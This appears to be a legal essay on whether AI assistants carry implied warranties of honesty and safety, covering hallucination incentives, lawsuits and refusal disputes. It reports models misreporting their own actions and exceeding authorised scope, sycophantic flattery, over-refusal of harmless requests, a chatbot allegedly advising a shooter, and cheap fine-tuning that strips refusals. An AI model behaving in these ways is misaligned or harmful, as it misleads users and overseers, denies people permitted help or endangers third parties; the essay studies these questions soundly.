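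Part of the problem arises in the first round of training, and would arise even if the training data contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, provided that there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If a model would missort 10% of statements about birthdays, it should get at least about 20% wrong when it produces them. Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first round should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

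Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. As a result, a model that never hallucinates ranks below an otherwise identical one that guesses when unsure. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and admitting ignorance would be better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would be enough.

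Human feedback pushes in the same direction. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. Rater preferences are therefore partly responsible for both false confidence and flattery.

This account matters to a warranty claim because it traces much of the fault to choices developers can change. A provider might fairly object that its model would fall in the rankings if it alone stopped rewarding guesses. But the tug owners without radios had the same excuse and lost, and this year's drop in OpenAI's hallucination rate suggests that a provider can act alone.

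### What OpenAI has withdrawn

Goods must pass without objection in the trade, and a provider's clearest objection to its own product is to stop selling it. OpenAI has pulled a product once after release and once before release, and honesty was at issue both times.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they proposed, and shared an exchange in which it congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Results from automated tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released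 the update anyway.

OpenAI had planned to release the other model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company expected to offer it in ChatGPT and Codex. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the deception as a failure to give an accurate account of what the model had done. This is dishonesty in the narrow sense, the same fault as reporting a $260 room as a $200 one.

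OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is probably better evidence of a trade standard than its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. A court might exclude the withdrawal as a repair made after the harm, but no customer had used GPT-6.1 when OpenAI shelved it. The decision also seems to reflect a settled procedure, since OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a new model.

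Neither decision proves that the models were unmerchantable. A bakery may throw away day-old bread that is still fit to eat, and a company under public scrutiny may hold itself to more than the legal minimum. The standard was also partly relative. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. That is a good reason for a company to wait, but it does not show how much deception is too much. One provider's decisions also do not establish a standard for the whole trade, though the case for one becomes much stronger if its competitors also hold back models that misreport their own actions.

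### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a much broader duty than any implied warranty would create. Their concern is "careless speech", their term for answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as true, but that contain errors, omit vital context, rely on one school of thought, or lack sources or signs of uncertainty. In one of their examples, from December 2023, Bing's chatbot was asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted. The former British prime minister had never been indicted, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a newspaper article that did not support it.

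They consider subtler errors more dangerous, because only an expert would notice them and because such errors accumulate in science, education and public debate. They searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found only a few, most of which are limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies.

A promising precedent is a German case from 2013. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. He lost in two courts before the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the suggestions infringed his personality rights. Although the court knew that autocomplete reflected what other people had searched for rather than what was true, it held that users expect the suggestions to have some real connection with the name. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but once someone told it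 about an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones in future.

This reasoning also supports an implied warranty, because it is based on what users expect of a product rather than what its maker designed it to do. It gives less support to a general duty to tell the truth, since the businessman won because of the damage to his reputation.

The proposal would require providers to minimise careless speech, draw on a range of sources, and involve the public in deciding how to align models with the truth. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include being open about training data and limitations, and building fact checking and confidence scores into the answers. Such a public duty could address harm that builds up across society, which a warranty cannot do because a buyer has to show that the product she paid for was worth less or caused her a loss.

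One of the three main objections is free speech. In the United States, false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that Congress could not make it a crime simply to lie about having won a military medal. A statute requiring chatbots to tell the truth would face a challenge on this ground, although courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. The *Garcia* court was not prepared to hold that it did at that early stage of the case. European law is more open to restrictions, and Wachter and colleagues argue that a strong enough public interest can override a company's freedom to do business.

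An implied warranty is less exposed to this objection. It applies to sellers of all kinds of products, and it requires compensation for a faulty product without banning any statement. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the law on promises applied to everyone, not just the press. A provider could answer that the newspapers made their promise voluntarily, whereas the law would impose the warranty. But American law usually lets sellers disclaim it.

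Another objection is that the duty asks for the impossible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose errors. Wachter and colleagues largely agree. They believe that models inevitably produce careless speech, so they propose a duty to minimise it. The proof is about accuracy, because it compares a model's output with the correct answer. It does not show that a model must report failed tests as passed. Kalai and colleagues add that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would be useless, but this example shows that errors come from attempting to answer, and a model can attempt fewer answers when it has little information.

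The hardest objection is that people disagree about what is true. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, for example, and few people would want the state or a company to pick the answer users get. Wachter and colleagues reply that nobody should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose is about procedure, such as presenting several viewpoints and the evidence for each. This works well for the minimum wage but badly for questions that only look disputed, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because someone still has to decide which views to include. They also accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech, which is a serious weakness in a legal duty.

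Judging honesty in the narrow sense mostly avoids this problem, because it involves comparing the model's statement with the model's own information. A court can find that an assistant misreported a file's contents without taking a position on policy questions such as the minimum wage.

### Defamation and government contracts

Defamation law already makes companies liable for some false statements, but it protects the person the statement is about. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams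 saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this early stage. The ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone, and it does not contradict *Walters*, which OpenAI won after the parties had gathered evidence and in which the only reader knew the output was false.

Starbuck also claims, based on what the chatbot told him, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, Adams would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. Courts should give a chatbot's statements about its own training little weight, because a model can make up a confession just as it can make up a birthday. The MASK paper found that GPT-4o was fairly good at identifying its own false statements, but that is very different from knowing what engineers intended when they trained it.

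A user who relied on Bard's account, for instance by cancelling a contract with Starbuck, would have no defamation claim of her own. She would need a promise from the provider, and the federal government has started to demand one for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring vendors that sell language models to federal agencies to meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order directs agencies to write the principles into their contracts, and to charge a vendor the cost of removing its model if the agency ends the contract over noncompliance. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance to agencies on carrying out the order.

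The truth-seeking principle turns two of the five meanings of honesty, accuracy and uncertainty, into express terms. The neutrality principle shows how easily a political demand can be attached to a demand for truth. The order refers to "woke AI" in its title and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. A later administration could keep the same wording and apply it to different views. A court that implied a standard for ordinary subscribers would do better to omit neutrality and start with whether the model's statements match its own information.

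Providers that accept the truth-seeking term from an agency will find it harder to argue that no model could meet such a standard. Careful buyers often write down what the law would give them anyway, as when a hospital specifies "sterile" scalpels in an order. Providers would therefore have only a weak argument if they cited the government's written term as a sign that buyers who don't ask for truthfulness aren't entitled to it.

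## Refusal of dangerous requests as an implied expectation

An assistant's honesty protects its buyer, but its refusals often protect other people from the buyer. If a man asks an assistant to help him plan an attack and it does so competently, he gets what he wanted, and the people he endangers did not buy the assistant. An implied warranty gives buyers a remedy when goods serve them badly, so it is poorly suited to cases where an assistant endangers others by doing what its buyer asked.

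### Three kinds of request

The law that fits best depends on whom a helpful answer would endanger.

| Kind of request | Example | Law that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous to the user | A man in despair asks for help in ending his life | Implied warranty if there was a sale, and tort |
| Dangerous to others | A man asks for help in attacking a crowd | Negligence and regulation |
| Lawful, but the provider dislikes it | A crime novelist asks how her detective could recognise a poisoning | Contract, where the refusal itself may be the breach |

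A warranty works reasonably well when the danger is to the user. Under *Denny*, goods must be minimally safe for their expected purpose, and people ordinarily talk to assistants about their troubles. An assistant that encourages a suicidal user is not safe for that purpose, even if he asked for the answer he got. The relevant expectations are those that people have when they subscribe, and few would choose an assistant that would help them die if they later became suicidal. They would also expect it to direct them to people who can help, because refusing and ending the conversation would leave them as alone as before.

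When a dangerous request threatens someone else, the warranty belongs to the person making the request rather than the potential victim. A subscriber hopes that a stranger's assistant will not help him poison her. If it does, her own warranty has not been breached, because her assistant worked properly and the provider supplied the harmful answer under the stranger's contract. To hold the provider liable, she needs either a right to sue on his warranty or a duty that does not depend on a contract.

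The three kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. A nurse, a worried parent, a suicidal person and a poisoner might all ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and the assistant can judge only from their words and the earlier conversation.

### Who besides the buyer may sue

Section 2-318 of the UCC lets some people sue on a warranty that a seller gave to someone else. It offers the states three alternatives:

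| Alternative | Who may sue | For what |
|---|---|---|
| A | The buyer's family, household and house guests | Personal injury |
| B | Any individual whom one could reasonably expect to use the goods or be affected by them | Personal injury |
| C | Any person, including a company, whom one could reasonably expect to use the goods or be affected by them | Injury from the breach, not only personal injury |

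Alternative A is the most common. If a mother pays for an assistant and it injures her teenage son, he can sue under any of the three alternatives, provided sales law applies. A stranger whom the subscriber attacks has no claim under A but might have one under B or C. Florida's version adds only the buyer's employees and agents to A, and California never adopted the section. Florida and California, which have the most prominent chatbot suits, are therefore among the hardest states for a stranger to sue in on a warranty.

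Even under B or C, the stranger would have to prove that the goods were unfit. A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can do this easily, because the brakes failed the driver too. But an assistant that helps with an attack has not failed its user, and a kitchen knife is merchantable even though someone can stab with it. The stranger would do better to argue that the model would not pass without objection in the trade, since the leading providers all train their models to refuse such requests. That test depends on what the trade accepts, not on what this buyer wanted. Under the drafters' comments, however, a seller can still disclaim the warranty in the usual way, so a valid "as is" clause would defeat the stranger's claim along with the buyer's.

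### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Injured users and their families have mostly sued in tort. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on February 3, coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination brings similar cases from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge was in place and barred challenges to the pleadings in the meantime.

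The petition covered eight of the twelve cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight involve deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and cautions that the petition is a partisan document. The petition alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that fostered psychological dependence, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, persistent encouragement to keep talking, and constant availability.

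These complaints are about much more than a failure to refuse. A chatbot could decline a dangerous request in the first message and still comply after 400 messages of sympathy and agreement. If the allegations are right, an expectation limited to refusing certain questions would not cover most of the fault.

According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), such suits typically plead strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection statutes. The list does not include implied warranty. Since tort claims avoid the obstacles of sales law, a warranty claim would add little for a bereaved family. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", which would help the company against both tort and warranty claims. The ruling in *Garcia* that a chatbot app can be a product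 does not bind the California courts.

Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14, 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding.

Two rulings from April 2026 concern dangers to people other than the user. In the first, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the related state cases would not resolve all the claims. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault.

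The other ruling directly protected a woman whose former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while its responses reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A warranty could not have given her this protection, because she had bought nothing and needed help before an injury rather than compensation afterwards.

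The first claim in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for an anonymous plaintiff in the same court, is negligent entrustment, the tort of handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. It suits dangers to others well because it depends on what the provider knew, or should have known, about a particular user. It does not require the car or the model to be defective.

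### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on his choice of weapon and on where and when he would find the most victims, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. News4JAX (2026) lists claims against OpenAI for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment and wrongful death, but no warranty claim. Joshi also argues that OpenAI should have done more than refuse. PBS reports that she alleges ChatGPT needed guardrails to let someone know that the police might have to investigate a planned attack.

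More suits followed, with Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall each suing in July. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley sued in August.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss several of these cases. In one, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a motion covering three suits, it argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi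 disputes that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The argument about factual information has some force. A student who wants a quiet lunch might ask when the student union is busiest, and it would be absurd for an assistant to refuse. But the same question means something else after a discussion of guns. Joshi's complaint also quotes ChatGPT discussing how many victims it takes for a shooting to make national news, which is much harder to describe as neutral information. The provider's duty to notice danger therefore depends on the whole conversation, and a jury deciding a negligence claim can consider all of it. A warranty that covered only the product's fitness on delivery would exclude most of that conversation.

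Expecting the assistant to alert someone goes further than expecting it to refuse, and mistakes do more harm. If one conversation in a million conceals a real plan and the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 conversations, about 100 innocent users will be reported for each real plan. Providers have begun with something more limited. Rinkerman quotes OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of an optional feature that lets adults nominate a trusted person, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm risk. A user who turns this on for her own protection can plausibly expect it to work, but it would not warn someone whom a user planned to harm.

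### Florida's own suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer protection statute, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. None alleges breach of an implied warranty.

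The consumer protection counts avoid two of the main obstacles to a warranty claim. The statute covers "any good or service", so the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT counts as goods. The complaint also treats users' data as a form of payment, so it includes people who use the free version. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

The defective design count comes closest to relying on an implied expectation. Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence", and treats this expectation as obvious. The claim is easier to accept because "proactively" limits it to a model that raises the dangerous idea itself. The expectation is harder to establish when users ask for such suggestions.

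The complaint also argues that ChatGPT's dangers, including the possible extinction of humanity, outweigh its benefits. This argument is too broad because it would make every advanced chatbot defective, however well it responded to a suicidal user, and would give a court no way to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state court where it began (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That decision concerned which court should hear the case. Other states filed eight more suits in October, and Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The newer complaints also allege that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around.

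### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states already require a response to users in crisis. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

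California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, prohibits a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. The operator must publish the protocol and, if it knows that a user is a minor, remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the statute lets people sue for certain injuries. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

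Whether SB 243 covers a general-purpose assistant is debatable. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. A tool that only checks grammar would not fit this definition, but ChatGPT arguably does, even though OpenAI sells it as an assistant, because it keeps information about its users between conversations and many of them confide in it.

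These laws make a crisis response one of the easiest behaviours to treat as an implied expectation. SB 243 also avoids the objection to warranty claims based on California's connected-devices law, because it gives injured people a right to sue. But both companion laws require a protocol rather than a perfect result, so a single failure would not prove a violation. The Hangzhou court's strict duty to review harmful and illegal content is broader, because it is not limited to dangers to the user.

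### What a safety benchmark measures

A court that implied an expectation of refusal would need some way to measure whether a model met it. One of the best-known benchmarks for this is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sends a model thousands of prompts, many of them hidden from developers, in 12 categories of hazard. These include violent crime, weapons capable of mass harm, suicide and self-harm, and child sexual exploitation, but also defamation, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Other models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

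Most of the grades compare the model with a reference built from small, openly available models. If the reference gave 20 unacceptable responses in every 1,000, the scale would work as follows:

| Grade | Unacceptable responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 60 |
| Fair | More than 30, up to 60 |
| Good | 10 to 30 |
| Very good | Fewer than 10 |
| Excellent | Fewer than 1, whatever the reference scores |

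In the first results, from December 2024, no model received a grade of excellent. Versions of Claude were among those graded very good, GPT-4o was graded good, and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was graded poor. Providers have since replaced most of these models, so the grades are useful mainly to show how much models available at the same time can differ.

The benchmark suits a warranty claim in one respect, because it compares a product with others in the trade. But it fits the San Francisco lawsuits poorly, since it tested single messages and the plaintiffs describe conversations that lasted weeks or months. It also gives no credit for helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would get the top grade.

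Tests of difficult conversations relate more closely to those complaints. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If the model responded badly to even one in 1,000 of them, it would fail 1,200 people a week.

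Determined users can defeat the safeguards of even the most carefully protected models. A buyer therefore cannot reasonably expect a model never to give a dangerous answer, but she can more reasonably expect it to respond safely when a user openly describes a crisis and is not trying to trick it.

### When the refusal is the defect

Users also complain that assistants refuse too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on a much larger set of prompts and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

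This trade-off is weaker in newer models. Anthropic reports that its models from late 2025 refuse well below 1% of harmless requests. But even at a low rate, most refusals can be mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a model refuses nine of those and 1% of the rest, about 100 of its 109 refusals are mistakes.

An assistant that often refuses ordinary, lawful requests is unfit for its ordinary purpose. If it refuses to tell a nurse which doses are toxic, she has paid for help she did not get. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer, because the user knows at once to look elsewhere. A court should therefore tolerate more mistaken refusals than dangerous answers, but fewer mistaken refusals where delay is dangerous, as when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach.

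Some refusals are deliberate policy rather than mistakes. A provider may decide that its model will not write erotic fiction or campaign material, although both are lawful. If the provider makes this clear before the sale, the limit is part of the product's description, and a buyer can hardly object to it. A limit that the buyer could discover only after paying is harder to defend.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

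The best-known dispute over lawful uses concerned contract terms. In July 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply the US Department of Defense under a contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

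Anthropic refused to drop its two limits by the February 27 deadline. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Neither preliminary ruling decided what a buyer may expect of a model when the contract does not mention refusals.

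The dispute also affected civilian purchasing. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause allowing agencies to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would expressly bar a system from refusing work because of the contractor's own discretionary policies, the kind of refusal the buyer had complained about.

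The government's demand for such a term suggests that it did not think the law already provided one. Anthropic likewise wrote its limits into its terms instead of relying on trade custom. Both sides knew what they wanted and could bargain over it. An individual subscriber cannot bargain, so the law needs a default for her. The most sensible default is that a model will help with lawful requests of the kind people ordinarily make, unless the provider has clearly told her otherwise.

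### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads a model's weights can change how it behaves, including what it refuses. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on one of their tests.

Sales law would seldom hold the provider responsible for harm that follows when a user removes a model's safeguard. There has usually been no sale, and the user has changed the product after delivery, so he can hardly complain that it no longer refuses. His victim could argue that the provider should have foreseen the change, but that claim belongs to negligence because it concerns the decision to release the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability would also not cover many open releases, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model commercially.

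A deployer may weaken safeguards without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the maker of the talking bear trains a downloaded model on fairy tales, it should retest the model's refusals before selling the bear. If it did not, and the bear told a child how to start a fire, the families would have a good warranty claim. The maker would struggle to blame the provider, which had supplied a model with working safeguards.

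### Negligence, strict liability and a tort warranty

Sales law covers so few of these cases that the choice is mainly between tort rules. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of the negligence standard, which requires reasonable care. Its breadth suits general-purpose models, and it covers failures that involve no sale, such as a stolen model or a careless open release. Under this standard, courts can also weigh benefits to people outside the case. A model that finds security holes helps both attackers and the people who fix the holes, and a developer that had to pay for every misuse might withhold the model from both.

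Ramakrishnan acknowledges two gaps. The first is that negligence law seldom requires care to avoid purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no claim against its careless developer. He would extend the duty of care to cover the release of models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The attorney general made a similar comparison in the remark about murder charges. The second gap is that carelessness inside an AI company is costly to prove. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone, though the developer could still respond with evidence of the care it took.

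Strict liability would spare the victim that argument, but it may penalise the companies that try hardest. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes this case in an article that The ALI Adviser summarises. Under a leading modern definition, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt. The maker of an AI safety filter typically intends a result, such as blocking harmful content. Every harmful answer that gets through is then a malfunction, and the maker is liable however careful it was, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

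Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 requests for help with violence. The first has no filter, and its model answers all of them. The second has a filter that stops 990. Under this definition, the second company is strictly liable for harm from the remaining ten answers, while the first is not, because it has no filter that could malfunction. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because victims could still sue the first company for an unreasonable design and would probably have a strong case. The second company's extra liability also depends on courts treating a filter's failure as a manufacturing defect, and Ramakrishnan doubts that this label suits the egregious flaws he discusses.

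Geistfeld proposes returning to the tort warranty to which he traces strict products liability. This warranty applies without a contract and despite any disclaimer. The test would be whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect perfection, so a rare failure would not automatically lead to liability.

This works well when the user is the person in danger. A subscriber who knows that safeguards sometimes fail may have to accept that an assistant will occasionally miss a subtle sign of despair, but not that it will encourage her to act on that despair. No general warning about mistakes would lead her to expect such encouragement.

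A warning works less well when a chatbot's user shoots a student, who was not the consumer and never saw it. Ramakrishnan argues that the law should consider society's expectations of safety, not only consumers'. If courts applied that idea to the tort warranty, a notice on the user's screen would do little to lower the standard owed to everyone else. The provider would have to show that its safeguards were as good as the public could reasonably demand, which is close to the existing negligence standard.
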